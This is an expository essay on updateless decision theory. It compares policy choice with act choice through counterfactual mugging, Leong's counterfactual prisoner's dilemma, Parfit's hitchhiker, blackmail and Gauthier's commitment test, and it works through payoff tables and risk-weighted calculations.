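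To act as you would have committed yourself to act, you have to choose the rule and also leave the observation out. You can check this in counterfactual mugging by making each change on its own. Let *q* be the probability that Omega has predicted you would pay. The cells compare paying with refusing:

| | Given that the coin landed tails | By the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an act | −$100 against $0: refuse | $5,000 × *q* − $50 against $5,000 × *q*: refuse |
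| Choosing a rule | −$100 against $0: refuse | $4,950 against $0: pay |

In the upper right cell, the agent gives heads its full one-half probability but still refuses to pay. The "do" operator sets the act from outside and leaves Omega's prediction unchanged, so paying only adds a one-in-two chance of losing $100. Conditioning on the act, as EDT does, wouldn't help either, because the agent hands over $100 only on tails, so supposing that it pays implies that the coin landed tails.

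The logical notion of causation also matters in problems with no observation to set aside, where being updateless makes no difference. One example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs used in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting pays $1 more whatever the copy does. A follower of FDT treats both choices as outputs of one procedure, compares $2 with $1, and cooperates.

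In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* attributes this choice to FDT not conditioning on what it sees, and points out that an updateless version of causal decision theory would do the same.

### Garrabrant's card game

In Scott Garrabrant's card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice has two observations to plan for, High and Low. Bob sees the card only if she shows it, but he knows how she thinks, and she loses *p*² dollars when he gives probability *p* to High. She has four policies:

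| Policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide both cards | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

If Alice draws Low, an updateful Alice shows it, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing, whereas an updateless Alice hides it and loses 25 cents.

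She does best by hiding her card because the penalty is squared. Bob is a good reasoner, so his probabilities average out to one half under every policy. She loses 25 cents each time if he always says one half, but an average of 50 cents if he says 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Any information she gives him spreads out his answers and so increases her average loss. If she shows a Low card with probability *s* and never shows a High one, her average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars, which rises from 25 cents at *s* = 0 to 50 cents at *s* = 1.

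Dai's correction also matters in this game. Suppose Alice starts with the policy of showing whichever card she draws and considers changing one act at a time. Whether she hides only the High card or only the Low one, drawing High still costs her $1, so her expected loss doesn't fall below 50 cents. She therefore has no reason to make either change alone, and she reaches the best policy only by changing both acts together.

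Garrabrant seems to play this way himself. *UDT1.01* mentions him in a round of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. He refuses to answer questions about which team he is on, whether he is a villager or a werewolf. If he answered only as a villager, his silence as a werewolf would give him away.

### Refusing blackmail

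In the card game and in counterfactual mugging, a policy changes what happens in another branch. A policy can also change which observations the agent is likely to make, as in the counterfactual blackmail problem from Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million. After release, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

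Suppose the virus is out. An agent that conditions on this fact compares losing $100 million by paying with losing at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this choice. An updateless agent instead compares policies from the beginning, before the virus is released. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing, so it adopts the policy of refusing.

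Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building agents that refuse to pay, even though it recommends paying once the virus is out. So a follower of CDT would design a trading agent to refuse, but would pay if he were in the agent's place.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher always threatens an agent that would pay and, with probability *e*, mistakenly threatens one that would refuse. If the damage is $150 million, the lower figure, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs an average of $150 million × *e*. Refusing is cheaper as long as *e* is below two thirds. But if *e* is above zero, some refusers will face a live virus and take the larger loss.

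Policy choice alone is not enough in a variant called retro blackmail. The researcher makes the prediction from a stolen copy of the agent's original code. Between the theft and the researcher's decision whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows this and works out how an agent with the original code would use that chance.

An updateless version of CDT still pays. It treats the stolen copy as causally separate from itself, so it believes it can't influence the prediction and expects that rewriting itself to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent certain that the copy would not rewrite itself would pay $49 million to avoid being altered to refuse. An agent that considers logical consequences reasons that the copy will do the same as it does, so it rewrites itself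 to refuse. The researcher foresees this from the original code and doesn't release the virus.

UDT and FDT are both meant to reason in this way. But when Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015, nobody had a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return. Dai's "mathematical intuition" is a placeholder for such an account.

### Does choosing by policy always do at least as well?

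Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents that choose policies outperform agents that condition on what they observe whenever the two methods recommend different things. They reason that an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible.

The reasoning is easy to make exact. Take an agent that updates and picks the best act after each observation, and write down what it does in every case. The result is itself a policy; call it *c*. Since *c* is on the list from which the updateless agent chooses,

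max EU(*π*) ≥ EU(*c*).

In the umbrella case, *c* is the best policy and the two sides are equal. In counterfactual mugging, *c* is to refuse, and the left side is greater by $4,950. "Outperform" is slightly too strong, because different policies can tie, for instance if they differ only after an observation that never occurs. Simple arithmetic shows that choosing by policy does at least as well, given some assumptions.

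One assumption is that payoffs depend on the agent's policy and not on how the agent arrived at it. Imagine an eccentric who examines how people reason and gives a million dollars to anyone who conditions on their observations. An updateless agent could do everything the winners do and still get nothing. No procedure is safe from such cases, since another eccentric could reward only updateless agents, so this isn't much of an objection to UDT in particular. But "always" then covers only problems in which the payoffs depend on what the agent would do.

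The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to find the best policy. *UDT1.01* estimates how this computation grows. Suppose an agent receives one of two possible observations at each step and can respond with one of two acts. Over ten steps, a policy must specify an act for each of 1,023 possible sequences of observations, including the empty one at the start. That makes 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. An agent that decides as situations arise only has to consider the ones it reaches. Any real agent would need a shortcut to the best policy, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that an agent using a shortcut will do as well as one that updates.

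*UDT1.01* adds that the updateless agent needs a vast amount of information about its environment before it has observed anything, whereas an agent that updates can learn much of this as it goes along. The updateless agent's policy is guaranteed to have the highest expected utility only under its prior, so the policy may turn out badly if that prior is badly wrong.

Even if you have a sound prior and unlimited time to calculate, the inequality compares only averages, so the better policy may still leave you worse off in some outcomes.

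## Which policies do better in every outcome, and which only on average?

A policy has a guaranteed gain over another if it leaves the agent better off in every branch. Write u(*π*, *s*) for the utility that policy *π* yields in branch *s*. Then *π* has a guaranteed gain over a policy *ρ* if

u(*π*, *s*) > u(*ρ*, *s*) for every branch *s*.

Decision theorists say that a policy *π* dominates another policy *ρ* if *π* does better in every branch. Many also use the word when *π* does better in some branches and equally well in the rest. *π* has an expected gain over *ρ* if its expected utility under the prior is higher but it does worse in at least one branch.

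In Nesov's problem, neither paying nor refusing does better in every outcome. Paying is $10,000 better on heads and $100 worse on tails, so it is $4,950 better only in expectation.

You can establish a guaranteed gain without knowing how likely the branches are. The difference in expected utility between two policies is

Σ P(*s*) × [u(*π*, *s*) − u(*ρ*, *s*)],

and if every bracket is positive, so is the sum, whatever the probabilities. An expected gain disappears once the prior gives enough weight to the branch with the loss. In counterfactual mugging, this happens when the prior probability of heads falls to 1/101. Two people who agree about all the payoffs can therefore disagree about whether paying has an expected gain, but they can't disagree about a guaranteed one. Nor does a guaranteed gain depend on how much risk you are willing to take.

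### A request on heads and a request on tails

In December 2019, Chris Leong published a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which paying does guarantee a gain. LessWrong credits both Leong and another contributor, cousin_it, who thought of it independently. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way it landed. Omega then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

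You now have a choice after each result, so there are four policies:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +9,900 | +9,900 | +9,900 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay on heads only | −100 | +10,000 | +4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |

Always paying yields $9,900 more than never paying in both branches, so it dominates never paying. It doesn't dominate either of the two mixed policies. If the coin lands heads, someone who pays only on tails gets $10,000, which is $100 more than someone who always pays.

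The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are you on heads and you on tails. If the coin landed heads and you would have paid on tails, refusing leaves you with $10,000 instead of $9,900. If you would not have paid on tails, refusing leaves you with nothing instead of a loss of $100. Refusing saves $100 in either case, and the same is true if the coin landed tails. Yet someone who refuses on both heads and tails ends up $9,900 behind someone who pays on both.

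A reader told Leong that, on learning that the coin landed heads, you should refuse and be someone who would have paid on tails, since that earns the full $10,000. Leong answered that this policy succeeds only half the time. He added that if you refuse because you know the result, you will also refuse on tails and get nothing.

The game amounts to two counterfactual muggings played with one coin. In one, you pay on tails for a prize on heads, and in the other the sides are reversed. In the table, paying only on tails has the same results as paying in Nesov's problem. With a fair coin, being willing to pay in just one mugging has an expected gain of $4,950 and a possible loss of $100. Being willing to pay in both guarantees $9,900, because however the coin lands, you pay $100 in one and win $10,000 in the other. An agent that refuses to pay whenever it sees that it has lost a gamble also gives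 up the guaranteed $9,900.

cousin_it could think of no opposite case, in which an agent that ignores its counterfactual selves is certain to do better than one that cares about them. In problems where payoffs depend only on what the agent would do, no such case exists for an ideal updateless agent. Its policy has the highest expected utility under the prior, and a policy that beat it in every branch would have a higher one still.

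### What dominance holds fixed

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, refusing dominates paying if you compare acts, but always paying dominates never paying if you compare policies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem. To argue that taking both boxes dominates, a follower of CDT changes the act while holding the prediction fixed. The paper compares this to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to a sum while the correct answer stays the same. If you instead hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the act, taking one box does better.

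They conclude that each way of imagining alternatives has its own dominance relation, so dominance can't serve as a neutral test between decision theories. They prefer to compare how much utility agents tend to achieve.

Their point also limits what a guaranteed gain can prove. The table of four policies holds only the coin fixed and lets both of your responses vary. A follower of CDT can accept every number in it and deny that he is choosing between its rows. He will say that on heads he can choose only what to do on heads, and that the prediction about tails has already been made.

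### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separated the two sorts of gain before Leong's post. In what he calls all-upside cases, choosing from an earlier standpoint is better for you in the situation you are actually in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. If the agent works this out before choosing, it takes both boxes, because it treats the prediction as a fact it can't change. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that settles its policy without using the calculation can take one box and get the million.

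Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The gain goes to other possible selves, who the agent no longer believes exist when it chooses, and whether there is any gain depends on the prior. Demski later added that all-upside cases require no trade-off, because the agent only has to recognise the better strategy.

Demski points out that one can construct decision theories that collect all-upside gains but not mixed-upside ones, and he gives an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, as an example. He thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would collect only the mixed-upside gains. A theory that chooses by policy, such as UDT, collects both.

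### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she is extremely good at detecting lies. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

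Followers of CDT and EDT keep the money once they reach the city, since they already have the ride and paying gets them nothing more. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them there.

If the driver is never wrong, someone who would pay in the city loses $1,000 and someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000, so paying has a guaranteed gain of $999,000 over refusing. The guaranteed gain is the same in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the predictor is never wrong, because someone who would take only the full second box gets $1,000,000 and someone who would take both gets $1,000.

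Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent. In each, a predictor provides something worth a million dollars to those who would then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers think you should pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the thought of dying in the desert sways them, or the feeling that keeping the money would betray someone who saved your life. They put little faith in intuitions that change with the story.

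The best policy for the boxes depends on what the predictor considers. In a later essay, *coherent care*, Demski describes an updateless agent that leaves the $1,000 behind even when it sees that the large box is empty. A reader objected that Omega predicts what you would do on seeing the large box full. If so, leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box does nothing to fill it, and the best policy is to take only the large box when it is full and to take the $1,000 when the large box is empty. With a perfect predictor, someone who follows this policy never sees the large box empty, so what they would do in that case matters only if the predictor can be wrong.

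Yudkowsky and Soares in fact make both the driver and the predictor right 99% of the time. The results in dollars are then:

| Policy | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse to pay her | −1,000,000 | 0 | −990,000 |
| Take only the second box if it is full | +1,000,000 | +1,000 | +990,010 |
| Take both boxes | +1,000 | +1,001,000 | +11,000 |

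If the driver is wrong, the honest hitchhiker dies and the dishonest one gets a free ride. With a 1% error rate, paying still has an average advantage of $979,010, and taking one box also still has an average advantage, but neither gain is guaranteed. By a strict reading of the definitions, both problems therefore become mixed-upside rather than all-upside cases. The hitchhiker's average gain lasts as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time.

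The kind of mistake the driver makes matters more than how often the driver makes it. If the driver sometimes leaves honest people behind but never gives a ride to anyone who would refuse to pay, then a policy of paying is sometimes better than a policy of refusing and never worse.

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, too, paying guarantees a gain only if Omega predicts perfectly. If Omega is right 99% of the time, someone who always pays gets $9,800 on average and someone who never pays gets $100. Someone who always pays will occasionally lose $100 because Omega misjudged them. But these averages are the same on heads and on tails, so paying is still better on average whatever you think of the coin. The only remaining gamble is on Omega's accuracy, whereas paying in counterfactual mugging is a gamble on the coin even if Omega is never wrong.

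### Who receives the gain?

A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that the gains go to different possible selves in both sorts of case, rather than to you in one and to other possible selves in the other. In the reader's view, the difference is that in counterfactual mugging you exist whatever you do, while in Agent Simulates Predictor acting differently would destroy the world you are in.

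In the hitchhiker problem, paying at the cash machine gets you nothing you don't already have. But if you were someone who would refuse to pay, a driver who predicts perfectly would have left you in the desert, and you would never have reached the machine. A follower of FDT reasons the same way in front of two full boxes.

Demski agreed with the reader and restated his distinction in terms of commitments, which rule out some possible worlds. Ruling them out is definitely an improvement in all-upside cases and a gamble in mixed-upside cases. He supposed that this distinction could differ from the one between situations whose existence your choice affects and those whose existence it doesn't.

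The examples already given show that it does come apart:

| | The gain is guaranteed | The gain is only expected |
|---|---|---|
| What you would do affects whether you get into the situation | Hitchhiker and transparent boxes, with a perfect predictor | The same problems, with a predictor that is sometimes wrong |
| You get into the situation whatever you would do | Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |

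In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions the claim that people who take one box do better, because your policy affects which situation you face. Whether the second box is full or empty, you get $1,000 more by taking both. People who take one box do better only if you also count their greater chance of facing a full second box. Schwarz agrees that counting this can make sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime, but he still thinks that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

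His objection is weaker against the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people have both just heard that the coin landed heads, and one always pays while the other never does. Omega makes them the same request, but the one who pays gains $9,900 and the other gains nothing. Their situations differ only in Omega's prediction, which neither can see. In this respect the game is closer to the original Newcomb's problem, where the second box is opaque.

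### Can you pay for your own sake?

Leong thought the game showed that we should evaluate policies instead of individual acts, and that this greatly weakened the view that only the branch you are in matters. Someone who accepted both points would have little reason to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

A commenter on Leong's post agreed that you should pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma but denied that this means you should pay in counterfactual mugging. The commenter argued that you can have reason to pay in the prisoner's dilemma without caring about your counterfactual self. Omega has predicted what you would do on the other result, and you would probably do the same as you are doing now. So paying is tied to receiving $10,000 in the real world, much as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is tied to receiving the million. In counterfactual mugging, paying gets you nothing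 in the real world. One can therefore consistently pay in the first game and refuse in the second.

EDT makes this reply precise. Suppose that paying now, rather than refusing, raises your estimate of the probability that you would pay on the other result by *d*. Paying costs $100 and raises your expected prize by $10,000 × *d*, so a follower of EDT pays if *d* is above 1 percentage point, without ignoring what he has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that the same reasoning fails with transparent boxes because the agent sees the prediction, so its act can't give it any further evidence about the prediction. In Leong's game, you see the coin but not the prediction. Leong's claim that updateful agents get nothing was therefore true of followers of CDT but not of every follower of EDT.

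Leong granted that paying in his game doesn't commit you to paying in counterfactual mugging, but he thought the game refuted one popular reason for refusing. This reason is the principle that any fact you know before you choose must stay true in every alternative you consider. Someone who knows the coin landed tails should then disregard what would have happened on heads. Leong argued that following this principle in his game would make you refuse whichever way the coin landed and give up a guaranteed $9,900.

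The principle doesn't have that consequence by itself. Even if you know that the coin landed heads and keep this fixed in every alternative, you still have to decide whether Omega's prediction about tails varies with your present act, and the principle doesn't settle that. Leong said he would treat the two responses as independent, setting aside what the agent knows about how it makes decisions. The other reader treated them as linked, and compared them to the choices of exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The wall color gives neither copy a reason to choose differently, and "heads" and "tails" don't either.

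The reader also criticized the principle itself for not distinguishing facts that depend on your decision from facts that don't. With a perfect driver, you reach the city only if you would pay there, whereas in counterfactual mugging the coin landed tails regardless of what you would do. This difference gives someone a reason to pay the driver and refuse Omega. Leong had said he couldn't see how to defend such an intermediate position without making an unprincipled exception for cases like the prisoner's dilemma, but the reader's distinction seems principled enough.

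This differs from the distinction between guaranteed and expected gains. Someone who reasons like the reader would presumably also pay a driver whose predictions are wrong 1% of the time, because whether she gives them a ride still depends heavily on what they would do. They would therefore accept some gains that are only expected, but refuse the one in counterfactual mugging because it never reaches them.

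### Unequal prices

After further thought, Leong conceded that the reader was right about the original game. An agent may well know that it will respond in the same way to both results without yet knowing which response it will choose. It then makes sense for the agent to treat the $10,000 as depending on its present act. Leong proposed to repair the argument by making Omega ask for $200 on tails and still only $100 on heads:

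| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +9,900 | +9,800 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |
| Pay on heads only | −100 | +10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +10,000 | −200 |

Always paying still dominates never paying. But the two requests now differ, so an agent that pays $100 on heads can't infer from consistency alone that it would pay $200 on tails. Leong suspected that an agent would now have to compare whole strategies to secure the gain.

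The repair weakens the link between the two responses but doesn't remove it. For a follower of EDT, paying $200 is worthwhile if it raises the probability that he would have paid on heads by more than 2 percentage points, rather than 1. Few people who think about the two requests would pay $100 for a prize of $10,000 but refuse to pay $200. Someone willing to pay $200 is very likely to be willing to pay $100, so the link should easily be strong enough.

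The link disappears completely only if an agent's response on one result carries no information about its response on the other. If such an agent values each act given what it has seen, it refuses both times, under EDT as well as CDT, and gives up at least $9,800 for certain. It would have avoided this loss by comparing policies. Leong's game therefore shows that valuing acts one at a time can make an agent miss a guaranteed gain, but only if the agent's responses are unconnected or if, like a follower of CDT, it ignores connections that aren't causal. A follower of CDT already loses in this way in Newcomb's problem, so the game gives him little new reason to change his mind.

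Leong revised the game in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* because the original hadn't explained his point as well as he had hoped. In the new version, Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would choose if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything to you, including how the coin landed, and asks you for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope. If it predicted that you wouldn't have paid, it does $1,000,000 worth of damage to you.

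Someone who always pays loses $1 in both branches, and someone who never pays loses $1,000,000 in both. One reader said he would refuse, because the person who saw the other result doesn't exist, so nobody would ever be harmed. Another pointed out that Omega would have predicted he would also refuse after the other result, and so would punish him in the real world. The first reader then acknowledged that he might have misunderstood who gets punished and when.

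Another complaint was that Leong had replaced a bribe with extortion. Some people think you should accept bribes and resist threats, because your policy affects how often others try each on you. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody will ever know what you did, that you can't discourage Omega, and that it won't do anything like this again.

The higher stakes make refusing look much worse, but they also make it easier to justify paying for your own sake. A follower of EDT will now pay if he thinks that paying raises the probability that he would have paid on the other result by more than one in a million. The new version therefore illustrates a guaranteed gain more vividly, but it is no better than the old one at showing that you have to care about branches you know to be unreal.

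In *coherent care*, Demski gives another account of what goes wrong when an agent refuses on both results. He argues that the parts of a single agent shouldn't work against each other, and that one sign of such conflict is a missed Pareto improvement, a change that would make things better at some of the agent's decision points and worse at none. Never paying in Leong's game misses such an improvement, since always paying would leave you $9,900 better off whether the coin lands heads or tails. Refusing in counterfactual mugging doesn't miss one if the agent judges by what it knows when it chooses, because it has a decision to make only on tails, where paying makes it $100 poorer. Demski still thinks accepting Omega's deal is better, but his argument for that relies on judging decision procedures by their average performance.

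## Should an agent accept only the gains that are guaranteed?

Someone who finds Leong's game convincing but not Nesov's can take a middle position. They follow the policy that an updateful CDT agent would carry out unless another policy is guaranteed to do better. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the updateful policy is never to pay, but always paying leaves them $9,900 better off whichever way the coin lands, so they pay. In counterfactual mugging, paying leaves them $100 worse off if the coin lands tails, so they refuse. They would also pay a driver who never misjudges a hitchhiker, and refuse to pay a blackmailer whose predictions are perfect.

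Demski nearly takes this position in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He suggests that an agent may need one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that offers some weaker guarantee in mixed-upside cases. In the comments he adds that all-upside updatelessness is roughly what we want, and that the mixed-upside kind fails when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. But he still wants an agent to pay Omega, so he gives some weight to gains that are only expected.

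### Why stop at guarantees?

A guaranteed gain doesn't depend on which prior is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a rule for people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. They judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any prior they take seriously. If the chance of heads is *h*, being someone who pays in Nesov's problem is worth $10,100 × *h* − $100 on average. A person who thinks *h* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a lowest figure of $2,930 and pays, while a person whose range goes down to 0.005 gets −$49.50 and refuses. Both would pay in Leong's game, where the figure is $9,900 whatever the range. The difference between guaranteed and expected gains matters little in Nesov's own problem, because everyone agrees that the coin was fair, but it matters more when you can't tell how likely the winning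 branch was.

If a gain is guaranteed, no version of you loses for the sake of another, so you don't need a reason to care about a branch you know isn't real. In Leong's game, however the coin lands, you can still approve of your policy once you know the result.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) bases a theory of commitment on this kind of approval. He argues that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than you would expect to be had you never made it. MacIntosh (2013) summarises the negative half of this test as the claim that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will make your life worse than if you had never formed the intention.

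Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day. The scholar is so good at reading intentions that only a sincere one is likely to convince him. By morning the money is either in your account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Gauthier says that you should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

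His verdict changes when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose you want a neighbor's help with your harvest and can offer to return it. If neither of you helps, your result is worth 5 to you. If you help each other, it is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and you find out which before your turn to help. The exchange is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on average, so promising looks like a good idea. But if you turn out to be unlucky, keeping your word fails Gauthier's test, because it leaves you with 0 instead of 5.

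You can sincerely promise only to return the help if you are lucky. The neighbor gets 10 if you return the help and 0 if you don't, so your promise is worth only 8 to them. They get 9 if neither of you helps, so they stay at home, and you end up with 5. As in counterfactual mugging, you lose an expected gain because someone can tell that you wouldn't accept the loss in the unlucky branch.

Gauthier had earlier defended the opposite view, that you should keep a commitment if it was reasonable when you made it and things have turned out as you then envisaged. He gave it up because someone in the unlucky branch has learned that the commitment was a mistake and would have to disregard this to keep it. Someone who keeps an ordinary promise hasn't learned this, since the neighbor helped as they had hoped. This gives the middle position a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. Soares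 and Fallenstein cite Gauthier as a forerunner of policy choice, but by his 1994 test you wouldn't pay Omega, because paying on tails leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never been willing to pay.

### Is this just caution about risk?

Suppose that, before the toss, someone offers you a bet that wins $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The possible results are the same as for a payer in Nesov's problem. A person who holds the middle position will take the bet, because they haven't yet seen how the coin landed and the bet is worth $4,950 on average. They refuse to pay Omega because by then they have seen the coin. A person who dislikes risk enough to refuse Omega would also turn down the bet.

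Maximin, the most cautious of the familiar rules, ranks options by their worst possible result. That result is −$100 for paying Omega and $0 for refusing, so maximin recommends refusing, even when applied to whole policies. It gives the same answer as the middle position here and in Leong's game, but the two differ elsewhere. Suppose that Omega, instead of rewarding payers on heads, takes $10,000 from anyone who would have refused on tails. A payer then gets $0 on heads and −$100 on tails, while a refuser gets −$10,000 on heads and $0 on tails. Maximin now recommends paying, because losing $100 is better than losing $10,000. But paying is still $100 worse on tails, so it has no guaranteed gain.

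| | Bet before the toss | Nesov's problem | Omega fines refusers on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, by policy | Take it | Pay | Pay |
| Maximin, by policy | Decline | Refuse | Pay |
| Guaranteed gains only | Take it | Refuse | Refuse |

Milder caution doesn't lead to refusal. Economists usually model it by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less to you the more you have. A standard choice is logarithmic utility, on which doubling your wealth is worth the same however rich you are. If you have *w* dollars, paying is then the better policy when

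½ log(*w* + 10,000) + ½ log(*w* − 100) > log *w*,

which simplifies to 9,900 × *w* > 1,000,000. You should pay if you have more than about $101. For someone with $1,000, being a payer is as good as having about $3,146 for certain.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this treats caution as a fact about the value of money, although a person could value every penny equally and still shy away from risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such a person. You start from the worst result and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*) that depends on its probability *p*. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) is less than *p*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance gets a weight of a quarter, and paying is worth

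−100 + 0.25 × 10,100 = 2,425.

Refusing is worth $0, so this person still pays. They would also pay with *r*(*p*) = *p*⁶, where the total is about $58, and would refuse only at around the seventh power. Someone that cautious would value a 50% chance of winning $10,000 at less than $100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Buchak's weights can also describe a fair distribution among your possible future selves, since they set how much the interests of the luckier ones count. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², your self on heads gets half the weight it would have in an ordinary expected-value calculation, but it stands to gain a hundred times what your self on tails loses. If *r*(*p*) is zero for every probability below 1, the rule becomes maximin. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's rule to weights with no finite limit, which can also accommodate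 maximin preferences. At Nesov's stakes, you would refuse Omega out of caution alone only if your weights were close to maximin. Most people who refuse must therefore have another reason, such as giving no weight to heads once they have seen tails.

### Two offers on one coin

A more serious worry for the middle position is that its verdict depends on how you divide up your choices. Leong's game combines two muggings on one coin flip. Suppose you get them as separate offers. Omega makes Nesov's offer, and Omega's twin makes the mirror image, asking for $100 on heads and rewarding you on tails if you would pay on heads. Neither Nesov nor Demski presents the problem this way, but the sums follow from Nesov's payoffs.

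If you accept only guaranteed gains, you get $9,900 when you consider the two offers together, but nothing when you consider them one at a time. If you start out refusing both, agreeing to pay Omega would lower your result on tails from $0 to −$100, so you would refuse. Even if you had already agreed to pay Omega, agreeing to pay the twin as well would lower your result on heads from $10,000 to $9,900, so you would refuse that too. Yet agreeing to both at once raises your result from $0 to $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

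The second offer can be much smaller. If the twin asks for only $1 on heads and pays $101 on tails, someone who accepts both offers gets $9,999 on heads and $1 on tails. For an agent that accepts only guaranteed gains, this small second offer turns paying Omega from something it should refuse into part of a guaranteed gain. Someone who goes by expected value makes the same decision about Omega with or without the second offer, because the expected values of the two offers add up.

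If you try to avoid this by always judging your choices together, a guaranteed gain from one source can offset the possible loss from an unrelated gamble. Someone certain to play Leong's game could also agree to pay in a mugging on a different coin and still end up at least $9,800 ahead of a person who refuses everything. The middle position therefore needs a rule for which choices to judge together, and the idea of a guaranteed gain doesn't provide one.

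### The same offer many times

Repetition raises the same difficulty. Suppose Omega plays Nesov's game with you ten times, with a fresh toss each time. Someone who always pays will gain $49,500 on average. A single heads brings in $10,000 and the other nine rounds cost at most $900, so they lose overall only if all ten tosses land tails. They would then lose $1,000, but the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. With a hundred rounds, one heads would still leave them $100 ahead, and the chance of losing would be 1 in 2^100.

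Independent tosses are essential here. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that if Omega keeps asking for $100 based on a single toss, the choice has the same structure as in a single mugging. If that toss lands tails, which has a probability of one half, an agent who pays ten times loses $1,000.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* appeals to repeated gambles to argue for maximising expected utility in general. If the gambles are independent and the stakes aren't too extreme, this policy will very probably give you the highest total utility over time. The textbook adds that this fails if you stake everything each time. With a 20% chance of a tenfold return, you would almost certainly be bankrupt after ten rounds. Omega's fixed price of $100 avoids this problem for anyone with a reasonable amount of money. But the argument doesn't apply to Nesov's problem, where the offer comes only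 once.

The gain is never guaranteed, however many rounds there are, so an agent who accepts only guaranteed gains should turn down the whole series. They should also refuse to pay a driver who is right 99% of the time, although this leaves them far worse off on average. Few people would want to go that far. An agent could instead accept gains that are nearly certain, but they would then have to say where they draw the line between a 1 in 1,024 chance of loss, which they accept, and a chance of one half, which they reject. They would also need the prior again to calculate the chances.

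Gauthier extends his test from single commitments to policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but it can still be rational if the firm is better off, with that cost included, than if it had never adopted the policy. The exception is what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, where an agent who carried it out would lose more than all the benefits of the policy put together. He holds that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if the chance of having to carry it out is tiny.

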